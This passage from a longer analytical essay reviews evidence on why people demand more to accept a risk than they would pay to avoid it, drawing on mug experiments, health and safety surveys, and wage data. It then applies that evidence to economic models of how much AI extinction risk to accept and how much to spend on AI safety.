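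### Caution about one's own values

People may also ask for more because they are not sure what a thing is worth to them. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) model this in *Caution and Reference Effects*. Suppose someone thinks a mug might be worth $1 or $2 to her. When she buys, the worst case is that the mug is worth only $1, so she offers $1. When she sells, the worst case is that she gives up something worth $2, so she asks for $2. Her asking price is higher than her offer even though she gives losses no extra weight.

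More generally, a cautious person values an option in several ways, converts each result into money and uses the lowest. The WTA/WTP ratio is then the highest possible value divided by the lowest, so a wider range produces a larger gap. Someone who knows exactly what a thing is worth has no gap, which fits the token markets, where each student's form stated the token's value.

The model also predicts that only sellers will value the mug more highly, because a cautious chooser values a free mug at the bottom of the range, just as a buyer does. That matches the first experiment with choosers, where buyers and choosers gave nearly the same values. It fits the second less well, because buyers there gave much lower values than choosers.

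Caution can also explain why the gap had so little to do with loss aversion over gambles. The person in the mug example is happy to take a coin toss between winning and losing the same sum, yet she still has a gap. However, the test by Chapman and colleagues only weakly supports the model, because a positive relationship would also have been consistent with it.

Evidence on familiarity and information is better support. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a review of 45 studies in which the gap was largest for public goods and other goods people do not usually buy, smaller for ordinary goods and smallest for forms of money. They also cite experiments in which learning a market price between the usual buying and selling prices shrank the gap considerably, while learning a very high or very low one widened it. Loss aversion could explain these results only if the pain of losing a mug changed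 with news about its price.

Caution could even explain the answers Thaler's students gave, but only if they were unsure whether removing a 1-in-1,000 risk of death was worth $2,000 or $500,000. That range is enormous, but few of them had ever had to price such a risk.

The model cannot reproduce the full pattern of how people respond to small probabilities, which is that they gamble on long shots and also avoid small chances of a loss. This weakness matters here because a catastrophe is often a small chance of a very large loss. Nobody observes the range directly, and a wide enough range can fit almost any ratio, so the experiments with price information are better evidence about the model than the size of any single gap.

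### Refusing to sell, and responsibility for harm

Some people may not regard safety as something to sell. Kahneman and colleagues mention this as one reason people ask for extraordinary sums to accept the loss of a public good, such as clean air. A payment to one resident for letting a factory pollute the whole town looks like a bribe, and a resident who thinks so may name an absurd price or refuse to name one. The same resident could name an ordinary sum they would pay for cleaner air, because that kind of payment isn't objectionable.

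A few refusals can raise an average enormously, but they did not cause the gap for mugs. Sellers' prices for the mugs clustered around a single peak, with no separate group demanding very high prices. Kahneman and colleagues contrast this with results from Boyce and co-authors, where the sums people demanded formed two clusters and the higher one could account for the gap.

People may also dislike causing a harm, as a student would by entering Thaler's room, even if they would put up with the same harm from another source. The mug experiments don't test this, because selling a mug hurts nobody.

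If people do charge for responsibility, it matters whether they charge a fixed amount or an amount that grows with the harm. In Thaler's 1980 example, people would pay $200 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk but ask $10,000 to accept it. If $9,800 of the second price was a fixed charge for bringing on any danger at all, and the other amounts rose in proportion to the risk, people would pay $2,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk and ask $11,800 to accept it. The ratio of the two prices would fall from 50 to about 6. If the charge for responsibility also rose in proportion, the ratio would stay at 50. Asking the same people about several sizes of risk could show which kind of charge they make.

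Responsibility is a plausible reason for the gap, but it has much less experimental support here than caution does. Thaler's two questions differ both in who brings on the danger and in whether the person starts out safe, so a large gap between the answers could come from either difference or both.

### Misunderstanding the procedure

Some economists doubt that the gap reflects preferences at all. In many experiments, people state a price and the experimenter then draws the actual price at random. People do best by stating their true price, because their answer decides whether a trade happens but doesn't affect the price. Someone who would sell a mug for $3 gains nothing by asking for $5, and would miss a sale if the price drawn were $4. In ordinary haggling, though, sellers can gain by starting high and buyers by starting low, so people who don't understand the difference may produce a gap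 by mistake.

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap*, combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had taken against such misunderstandings. Participants received extensive training and practised with the procedure before they stated any prices, and their answers were anonymous. With these controls, the study found no significant gap for mugs.

The token markets only partly answer this criticism. They show that students could follow the rules when a token's value was printed on their form, but students had to work out a mug's value for themselves, and they might have fallen back on haggling in the process.

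Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) ran new experiments with similar procedures. They also found no gap for mugs, but found a significant and persistent one for lottery tickets. They pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's study had produced a gap for lotteries, in data that the published paper left out. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that all the mug data count against the endowment effect, and that the lottery gaps are associated with unstable attitudes to uncertainty.

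Even the result for mugs is disputed. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried and failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's findings. Procedure can clearly change the size of the gap, but it is less clear that good procedure removes it. The lottery results matter more than the mug results for questions about risk, since a danger is itself a kind of lottery. In the lotteries, the gap remained after training. If attitudes to uncertainty are as unstable as Plott and Zeiler suggest, that would be a problem for any survey about risk.

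### A large, unfamiliar, collective risk

An AI catastrophe differs from losing a mug in its size, in how little experience anyone has of it, and in who would bear it. The table shows what each explanation implies for a question about such a risk, and which change to the question should shrink the gap if the explanation is right.

| Explanation | Ratio when the risk is small | As the risk grows | What should shrink the gap |
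|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Almost 1 | Rises | A smaller risk |
| Loss aversion, λ = 2 | About 4, or 2 if giving up benefits is not a loss | Rises if λ stays fixed | Benefits that people do not yet feel they have |
| Caution | Top of the range of values divided by the bottom | Depends on the range | Information that narrows the range |
| Fixed charge for responsibility | Very large | Falls | A danger that arises whatever the person decides |
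| Misunderstanding | Any size | No clear direction | Explanation and practice |

Caution could produce the largest gap for AI, because nobody has traded AI's benefits against a chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks the benefits might be worth anything from a 1 percent risk to a 10 percent risk. If she is cautious, she would accept only a 1 percent risk to get AI but would not give it up until the risk reached 10 percent. If she learned more and narrowed the range to between 3 and 5 percent, the ratio between her two answers would fall from 10 to less than 2. Hearing experts give wildly different estimates could instead widen the range and raise the ratio.

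Loss aversion should depend on which benefits the question mentions. In informal trials, Kahneman and colleagues found a weaker endowment effect when people had only a chance of receiving a good, or a right to receive it later, than when they held it in their hands. People may therefore resist losing an AI tool they use every day more than losing a medicine that AI might one day discover. But people can also come to count on benefits they only expect, and losing those would then hurt too.

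Anyone who accepts the risk of an AI catastrophe also accepts it for other people, who may not have agreed. That could make people demand more, or refuse altogether. But a citizen has only a small part in a national decision, and may feel less responsible for it than for entering Thaler's room. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases could also see turning it down as harmful. It is therefore unclear whether a sense of responsibility raises or lowers the amount people ask for, and surveys would have to vary the person's role to find out.

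Misunderstanding is a particular worry with polls, where people usually answer hypothetical questions without any training. They may treat a question about acceptable risk as a chance to protest against AI companies or as the start of a negotiation.

A survey could best measure the psychological part of the gap by asking about a small risk, where consistent preferences produce almost no gap. It would have to ask people both about giving up AI's benefits and about the risk they would accept to get them. People's buying and selling prices for the lottery tickets were almost unrelated, so there is probably no fixed multiplier that would convert a person's answer to one question into their answer to the other.

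## How large the gap is for health and safety risks

Most health and safety research concerns small risks, such as one more poisoning for every 10,000 bottles of insecticide. People with consistent preferences would not show a large gap for risks this small. Most studies find a gap, but its size varies greatly, and a study of American workers found almost none.

### Pooled ratios

An early meta-analysis by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) combined results from existing studies of many kinds of goods. The ratio of mean WTA to mean WTP averaged 7.2 across those studies, according to *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates* (Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, 2014). *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found a lower average of 3.28 overall, but 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety.

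Healthcare alone gives lower ratios. Researchers who searched the literature up to February 2017 found 13 papers with 19 comparisons of the two prices, and the ratios ran from 0.60 to 4.01. (At 0.60, people would pay more for the care than they would take to go without it.)

| Goods | Average WTA/WTP ratio | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds (Horowitz and McConnell) | 7.2 | Average of mean WTA ÷ mean WTP |
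| All kinds (Tunçel and Hammitt) | 3.28 | Mean WTA ÷ mean WTP, analysed as logarithms |
| Environmental goods (Tunçel and Hammitt) | 6.23 | The same |
| Health and safety (Tunçel and Hammitt) | 5.09 | The same |
| Healthcare, 15 comparisons | 1.73 | Average of mean WTA ÷ mean WTP |
| Healthcare, 9 comparisons | 1.58 | Average of median WTA ÷ median WTP |
| Healthcare, 2,661 people in six studies | 1.86 | Model of each person's own ratio |

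The kind of average matters because a few studies report very high ratios. If three studies find a ratio of 2 and a fourth finds 50, the plain average is 14, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 4.5. *Is there a kink in consumers' threshold value for cost‐effectiveness* (O'Brien, Gertsen and colleagues, 2002), an older review, reports ratios as high as 89.4 among just seven environmental studies. Medians are less sensitive to people who name huge sums. Among the nine healthcare comparisons that used medians, the middle ratio was exactly 1, so in at least half of them willingness to accept was no higher than willingness to pay.

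### Why the health figures disagree

The 5.09 for health and safety comes from 11 studies, seven of which are not in the healthcare pool. Those seven mostly asked about traffic, workplace or product safety and generally found larger ratios, so people may react more strongly to a loss of safety than to a loss of care. But O'Brien and colleagues' review suggests the opposite, with ratios of 1.1 to 3.6 in four safety studies and 1.9 to 6.4 in two healthcare studies. The 6.4 is unreliable because it comes from a study that compared unequal changes. People sold the whole difference between no injury and a full injury but bought only the difference between a small injury and a full one. When the pools are this small, one unusual study can change an average a lot.

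The healthcare studies also asked about modest, familiar things, such as an hour of help from a relative or a visit to a family doctor. Many of them put both questions to the same people, who may have used their first answer as a guide to the second. The gap also seems to depend on the severity of the illness. Kniesner and colleagues cite a survey by Chilton and co-authors in which it narrowed as the health complaint became milder.

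About 14 percent of the people in the six healthcare studies gave a price of zero for buying, selling or both, and the ratio is undefined when WTP is zero. Excluding these people lowers the average ratio, while replacing their zeros with small sums raises it considerably. A zero can mean that a person doesn't value the care or that they object to paying for it. The ratio was also higher among people on low incomes, who have less money to pay with.

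### What shrinks the gap

Tunçel and Hammitt confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods. The gap was also smaller when people had experience valuing the good, in real markets or through repeated rounds of an experiment. Methods that reward truthful answers, such as a randomly drawn price, reduced it too, although Horowitz and McConnell had not found this. As with the mugs, hypothetical questions did not fully explain the gap. Students showed smaller gaps than other people, so classroom experiments may understate the gap in the general population.

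Repeated trading seems to narrow the gap less when health is at stake. *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* (Guria, Leung and colleagues, 2005) describes two older experiments. In a 1987 auction, people stated what they would pay to avoid consuming a foul-tasting but harmless substance and what they would charge to consume it. The gap was at first as large as in many surveys, then shrank greatly over repeated rounds, mainly because people lowered the sums they asked for. In 1994, Shogren and co-authors compared a candy bar with a sandwich that carried a very small risk of food poisoning. With repeated trading, the gap disappeared for the candy bar but persisted for the risk, even though people traded just as often and had full information about it.

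Shogren and co-authors took this as support for Hanemann's theory, because a candy bar has close substitutes and health does not. Guria and colleagues doubt that a lack of substitutes can produce such large gaps. People drive when public transport would be safer, so they evidently trade some safety for comfort and time. Guria and colleagues suggest that people may instead focus on different outcomes when answering the two questions. Someone asked to pay for a small reduction in risk may think about how unlikely an accident is anyway, while someone offered money to accept more risk may imagine having the accident and knowing that they took money for it.

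### Refusing any price

In *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) surveyed about 1,500 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper examined a new insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner with a realistic label. Interviewers said that the current insecticide cost $10 a bottle, or the current cleaner $2, and that it caused 15 injuries of each of two kinds per 10,000 bottles. They asked how much more the shopper would pay for safer versions, and what discount the shopper would want on a version that caused one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles.

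Most shoppers would not take the riskier version at any discount. Interviewers asked shoppers who refused it even for free how much they would have to be paid to use it, and 62 to 77 percent still refused. In a pilot where the riskier version meant five more injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles, almost everyone refused it.

| Product and household | Would pay to remove 5 injuries of each kind | Would charge for 1 more of each kind | Ratio per injury | Refused any price |
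|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $2.86 | 14 | 77% |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $3.19 | 9 | 68% |
| Cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $5.52 | 42 | 62% |
| Cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $1.28 | 6 | 74% |

The ratios in the fourth column divide each payment by five, as if removing one injury were worth a fifth of removing five. That probably exaggerates the gap, because shoppers would pay less for each further reduction. Households without young children, for example, would pay $1.37 to remove ten insecticide injuries of each kind, only slightly more than they would pay to remove five. But there is a gap even without the division, because shoppers in all four groups wanted more money to accept one extra injury than they would pay to remove five. If removing one injury was worth as much to them as removing five, the ratios would still be between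 1.3 and 8.5.

These ratios also compare what the whole sample of shoppers would pay with what only a minority would charge, since shoppers who refused to name a price could not be counted in the second amount.

Shoppers would also pay extra to eliminate a risk. Households without young children would pay $1.04 to cut each kind of insecticide injury from 15 to 10, another $0.34 to go from 10 to 5, and another $2.41 to go from 5 to none. Surveys will therefore show a smaller gap when respondents can pay to eliminate a risk than when they can pay only to reduce it by the same number of injuries.

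Refusals were much less common in a New Zealand survey of road safety that Guria and colleagues carried out in 1997 and 1998. They interviewed people at home for about 45 minutes and spent the first half preparing them for the questions. People thought about different injuries, estimated their own risk on the roads, considered what else they could buy with various sums, and practised the kind of choice they were about to make.

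They then imagined that their household had to move. One area had the same road risks and cost of living as their present home. In another, every member of the household would be 20 percent more likely to be killed or injured on the roads, but living costs were lower. A computer adjusted the saving until the person found it hard to choose between the two areas, which gave the WTA. For the WTP, the alternative was a safer area with higher living costs. Since the household had to move either way, nobody could prefer the safer option just to avoid the trouble of moving.

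Half the sample (510 people) valued a 20 percent change in both directions. Their median WTA was NZ$2,250 a year and their median WTP was NZ$275, a ratio of about 8. More than 90 people said no saving would be enough. To calculate means, Guria and colleagues counted these refusals, and every answer above NZ$20,000, as NZ$20,000. This gave a mean WTA of NZ$6,280 and a mean WTP of NZ$1,672, a ratio of just under 4. A higher cap would have made the ratio larger.

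This is stronger evidence than the shoppers' answers because the two questions had the same format and size of risk. Neither the order of the questions nor the first sum on the screen made a significant difference. The other half of the sample valued a 50 percent reduction in risk. Its median WTP was NZ$600, about 2.2 times the first half's, for a reduction 2.5 times as large. This suggests that people were paying attention to the size of the risk, which respondents in many surveys do not do. Guria and colleagues concluded that the gap probably reflects real preferences, in which losses count for more than gains, although they did not rule out some bias.

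Fewer than one in five of the New Zealanders refused every sum, compared with most of the shoppers. The preparation may explain the difference, or it may be that living more cheaply in a town with worse roads is a more ordinary trade-off than being paid to use a more poisonous insecticide. Either way, the share of people who call a risk unacceptable at any price seems to depend heavily on how researchers present the risk.

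### Rising bills and falling bills

When a person accepts a risk for money, the danger goes up and their costs go down. To separate these two changes, Viscusi and Huber (2011), in *Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk*, analysed answers from 4,745 adults in a national survey of American households about stomach illness from tap water. Everyone started from their current water bill and a 5 percent yearly chance of an illness that usually lasts about a week. Each person then answered one of four versions of the question, which match the four questions about the 1-in-1,000 disease.

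In the version about paying for an improvement, for instance, people chose between their current water and a treatment that would cut the yearly risk from 50 to 30 in 1,000 and add $100 to their bill. Further choices narrowed down the price at which they would switch. The table gives the average price for a 1-in-1,000 change in risk.

| Question | What people chose between | Mean from the statistical model | Mean of the raw answers |
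|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for an improvement | A higher bill with less illness, or no change | $12.50 | $8.30 |
| Pay to avoid a worsening | A higher bill, or more illness | $12.52 | $8.25 |
| Accept payment for forgoing an improvement | A lower bill, or less illness | $22.80 | $13.13 |
| Accept payment for a worsening | A lower bill with more illness, or no change | $57.10 | $17.38 |

The usual WTA/WTP ratio, which compares the last row with the first, is 4.6 in the model and 2.1 in the raw answers. The difference comes from people who chose the safer or the cheaper option every time. The raw figures record them at the most extreme price the survey offered, whereas the model estimates how far beyond that price they would have gone. The survey shows fairly clearly that people asked for at least twice as much as they would pay, but the 4.6 ratio depends on assumptions about prices the survey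 never offered.

People were consistent in the first two rows, where they would pay the same amount to prevent extra illness as to reduce the illness they already faced. A consistent person would also give the same price in the last two rows, but people demanded far more money to accept extra illness than to give up a reduction.

Viscusi and Huber conclude that the gap comes mostly from whether people's bills rise or fall. The direction of the bill always made a difference, but the direction of the risk made none when the bill was rising. Their modelled averages support this conclusion less clearly. When the bill and illness both fall, the price is 1.8 times what people would pay for a fall in illness. If illness rises instead, the price is multiplied by a further 2.5, so the direction of the risk mattered a great deal when the bill was falling. Income effects are far too small to explain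 these differences. Viscusi and Huber estimate that even the largest change in a bill, $120 a year, would alter the prices by less than a cent.

### Workers in dangerous jobs

Wages provide evidence from real decisions about the risk of death. US agencies base the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly on wage data, which arguably measure how much extra pay workers require to accept danger, but evaluating a safety rule requires knowing what people would pay to reduce it. If WTA were seven times WTP here too, a VSL of $7 million would have to fall to about $1 million, and many safety rules would no longer be worth their cost.

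Kniesner and colleagues tested this by following American men who changed jobs between 1993 and 2001. They matched each man's industry and occupation to its rate of fatal accidents, which averaged about 6 deaths a year per 100,000 workers. They could learn about WTA from men who moved to more dangerous jobs for higher pay, and about WTP from men who took lower pay for safer jobs. About 46 percent of the job changers moved to higher risk and 51 percent to lower risk.

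In one of the paper's preferred models, the value of a statistical life was $6.5 million for moves to riskier jobs and $6.6 million for moves to safer ones. Across all ten comparisons in the paper, willingness to accept was on average about 17 percent higher than willingness to pay, and the difference was never statistically significant.

These estimates are imprecise, though. The 95 percent confidence interval around the $6.5 million figure runs from minus $4 million to $17 million. The preferred models rule out ratios above about 3, but simpler models fitted to the same data cannot rule out ratios of 5 or 6. The wage data are therefore stronger evidence against Horowitz and McConnell's ratio of 7.2 than against a ratio of 2 or 3.

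Kniesner and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers might differ from people in experiments. Workers make job decisions repeatedly, learn about hazards from experience and have much more at stake. They can move towards more danger or less. They also move from one very small risk of death to another, whereas someone who sells a mug goes from certainly owning it to certainly not owning it. This last reason is hard to reconcile with the surveys, because most shoppers refused an increase from one small risk to another, from 15 injuries per 10,000 bottles to 16.

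Experience is a better explanation and fits the pooled studies, although the risky sandwich result suggests that practice may not be enough. Another possible explanation is that people who strongly dislike danger avoid dangerous jobs altogether. Suppose a mine needs three workers, and ten people live nearby. Three would accept the extra risk for $350 a year, and the other seven would refuse $50,000. The mine hires the three, and the wage data show a price of $350. If the Greensboro shoppers had been choosing jobs, those who refused every discount would not have been among the workers who took on more risk.

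Among men who change jobs, the data should, if anything, exaggerate the gap, because a man who accepts a riskier job has received at least the minimum he would accept, and one who takes a pay cut for safety has given up no more than the maximum he would pay. A ratio close to 1 is therefore good evidence that these men had no large gap, provided they knew how their risk had changed. Those who moved to more dangerous jobs ended up with an average risk of about 9 in 100,000 a year, compared with 3 in 100,000 for those who moved to safer ones, and workers could easily overlook a difference of that size.

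Some economists doubt that workers are paid more for taking on danger, and Dorman and Boden (2023), in *Risk without reward*, call such compensation a myth. If they are right, the similar wage changes in the two groups are weak evidence of what workers want in return for risk. Kniesner and colleagues' own data give some reason for caution, because the estimated VSL among men who stayed in the same job was either statistically insignificant or negative. They attribute this to recorded risk varying much less for these men, which makes any effect on wages harder to detect.

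### From small risks to a catastrophe

None of these studies covered a danger that could kill everyone. The shoppers and water drinkers valued injuries and short illnesses. The drivers and workers faced a tiny risk of death, and if they had died, their families and society would have survived.

The size of an AI catastrophe should widen the gap. When risks are large, even people with consistent preferences would demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, and this difference would add to the psychological one. Compensation would also be worth less if the catastrophe killed everyone, because people could not leave the money to their children, as a miner can with the extra pay from a dangerous job.

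People would have little chance to learn how much they would pay or accept for a change in extinction risk. They have driven cars and drunk tap water all their lives, and workers can leave a job that turns out to be too dangerous, but nobody can get similar experience with extinction risk. The safety of a whole society is also a public good, which makes it more like environmental goods, whose average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay is 6.23, than like a private good such as a visit to the doctor.

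The workers' ratio of about 1 is a particularly poor guide to catastrophe risk, because people who hate danger can avoid jobs like mining but not a global catastrophe. An estimate for the whole population would have to include the amounts these people would demand, and if some of them would refuse any sum, no payment could compensate everyone.

Other differences might narrow the gap. Many of the hoped-for benefits of AI, such as new medicines, would themselves reduce the risk of death. People may find it easier to compare one risk of death with another than to price one in dollars, so caution would affect their answers less. The New Zealand survey also suggests that fewer people would refuse outright if they had time to prepare and chose between two possible futures instead of naming a price for danger. But the gap in that survey was still large, and none of these studies tested a trade between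 two risks of death.

They also did not test whether it matters that everyone would die together. Some people might find a shared death easier to accept than dying alone and leaving a family behind, while others might demand far more to accept the risk because humanity would have no future.

It is also unclear how small a risk would have to be before most people would name a price for it. Most of the shoppers refused to accept even one extra injury of each kind, though the bottles they already used carried 15 times that risk. If most people told a pollster that no risk of an AI catastrophe was acceptable, they might mean that the danger was too large, or they might be refusing to trade away any safety at all.

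## Economic models of AI that ask each question

There are no wage data or market prices for a chance of human extinction. Economists instead fit a utility curve to the trade-offs people make over small risks, then calculate what someone with those preferences would accept or pay when everyone's life is at stake. Jones calculates what risk is worth accepting for AI's gains in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) and what is worth paying for safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Both papers use the same kind of curve and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, and in both the catastrophe kills everyone.

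### The risk that faster growth is worth

In Jones's simplest model, a society can run AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a small chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 today and rises as people get richer, so at some point society should stop. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, it should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption. On the log curve that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 percent, and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never start, because 2 percent of 6 is already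 more than 10 percent. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration, and the answer changes completely between them.

His second model avoids the problem by working out the risk instead of assuming it. Adopting AI carries a one-time chance δ that everyone dies at once. Survivors then enjoy faster growth forever. Let U be the total well-being of everyone over time, with later years counting for less. Adoption is worthwhile if

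(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

and the risk cutoff, the value of δ at which the two sides are equal, is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI)

When γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, so it always falls short of its ceiling of 7 by 1/c. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year and assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, so the total discount rate is 2 percent. A constant 7 a year is then worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. The shortfall shrinks as consumption grows, so the growth rate is added to the discount rate when calculating the total shortfall. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the total shortfall is 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 25. With AI, it grows by 10 percent a year and the total shortfall is 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3. So U is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the cutoff is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 percent.

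Jones repeats the calculation for other curves, for an AI that also halves the death rate, and for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Utility curve | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly log (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
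| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth raises the cutoff only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because utility was already within 8.3 of its maximum of 350. Jones finds the near-log results for a singularity unappealing, since with log utility infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

In Jones's model, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Halving the death rate reduces the total discount from 2 to 1.5 percent a year, which makes a constant stream of utility a third more valuable. An extinction risk of about 25 percent would cancel that gain, so people would accept up to that much risk for longer lives alone, however steeply the value of extra consumption falls. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". His assumption that medicine doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years is ambitious, but with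 γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, even a 10 percent fall in the death rate would double the cutoff, from 4.9 to 9.7 percent.

The cutoffs also depend on how much a person consumes, so a single national cutoff hides differences between people. On the curve with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a 10 percent risk for the same growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 2.4 percent.

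Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. This second result depends heavily on a total discount of only 0.05 percent a year with AI, against 0.55 percent without it, which makes the future with longer lives about 11 times as valuable. In a simpler example with no discounting, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, Jones gets a cutoff of 50 percent.

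### What to spend once AI is coming

The 2025 paper starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US output (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues estimated society's willingness to pay to avoid the pandemic at 28 percent of GDP.

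The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Spending is at the right level when the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done if someone had consumed it. Jones writes this condition as

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here, s is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η (eta), is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1 percent and V is 180, all values he considers low, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

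The full model adds a curve for how much safety spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows the best level of spending in the baseline and how it shifts when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
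|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

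These results are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 calculation. At baseline, the country spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, about $134,000 per person in total, and the risk falls by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Its condition compares the value of life with consumption over the whole ten-year spending period, but the draft enters $10 million as 180 times one year's consumption instead of 18 times ten years' consumption.

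With that change, the risk would have to be ten times as large to justify the same spending. Optimal spending in the model would be 15.8 percent of GDP for a 10 percent risk, 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk, and nothing for a 1 percent risk. A simpler check gives the same answer for a 1 percent risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that, at baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. This would cost $85,000 per person for a reduction worth $25,000.

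The case for large spending therefore depends more on the size of the risk than the draft suggests. It still holds for anyone who accepts the median estimates of 5 or 10 percent that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers. It could also hold for smaller risks if the first safety research is much more productive than the model assumes. In the same slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, is straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, that sum would pay for itself if it lowered Americans' risk of death by about 3 in 100,000, for instance from 1 percent to 0.997 percent.

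*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research. The model centres on uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill everyone. In a scenario based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk. One slower plan cuts the risk to 8 percent, provided safety research is at least about two-thirds as productive as the group's judgments imply. Under that plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The paper reports the risk and this loss separately and does not convert one into the other.

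If the catastrophe killed everyone, Jones's planner with γ = 2 would gladly pay that price for such a large fall in risk. But the planner would refuse AI at the remaining 8 percent risk unless AI also lengthened lives. A planner can therefore be willing to pay for a safer plan without accepting the risk that remains.

### Two answers from the same preferences

Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, puts both of Jones's papers into one framework, in which someone chooses an action that affects both the chance of catastrophe and how good life is if none occurs. The papers differ only in what that action is.

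| | *The AI Dilemma* | *How Much Should We Spend…* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting world | No advanced AI | AI on its way, with its growth and danger |
| Choice | Whether to adopt AI, or how long to run it | How much income to spend on safety |
| What people give up | Safety | Consumption |
| What they get | Growth and perhaps longer lives | A lower risk |
| Form of the answer | A probability | A share of GDP |

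The attitudes toward extinction in the 2024 and 2025 papers are compatible, though a reader could take the first as fairly relaxed and the second as alarmed. At Jones's usual discount rate, a 1 percent risk is below every cutoff in the 2024 paper but justifies spending more than a tenth of GDP in the 2025 paper. The unit problem exaggerates this contrast, but the attitudes would be compatible even without it.

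The model from the 2024 paper can be used to answer both questions with the same curve, growth rates and discount rate. With γ = 2, the planner is indifferent between no AI and AI with a 4.9 percent risk, which is the cutoff. Now suppose AI is certain to arrive and the planner can pay to make it safe. If everyone gave up two-thirds of their consumption forever, the shortfall from the utility ceiling would triple from 8.3 to 25, and U would be 325, the same as without AI. So the planner would just accept a 4.9 percent risk to get AI, but would pay up to two-thirds of all consumption to remove that risk if AI were coming anyway. To remove a 1 percent risk, the planner would pay up to 29 percent.

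These payments are large because the world with AI is so rich. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year, people who give up two-thirds of it would be back at today's level in 11 years. Accepting a risk puts existing lives at stake for extra consumption that soon loses its value, while paying to remove the risk gives up some of that consumption to protect the same lives.

Neither paper includes loss aversion, and neither planner favors the status quo for its own sake. The difference between the papers' results is therefore not evidence that people would answer the two questions about AI differently for psychological reasons.

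Lashkari doubts that one can separate how intensively to develop AI from how much to spend on safety, because most proposals for reducing catastrophe risk would also affect AI development. For example, a rule requiring companies to test their models for six months would both add to safety spending and delay AI's benefits.

### A planner who would give up most consumption

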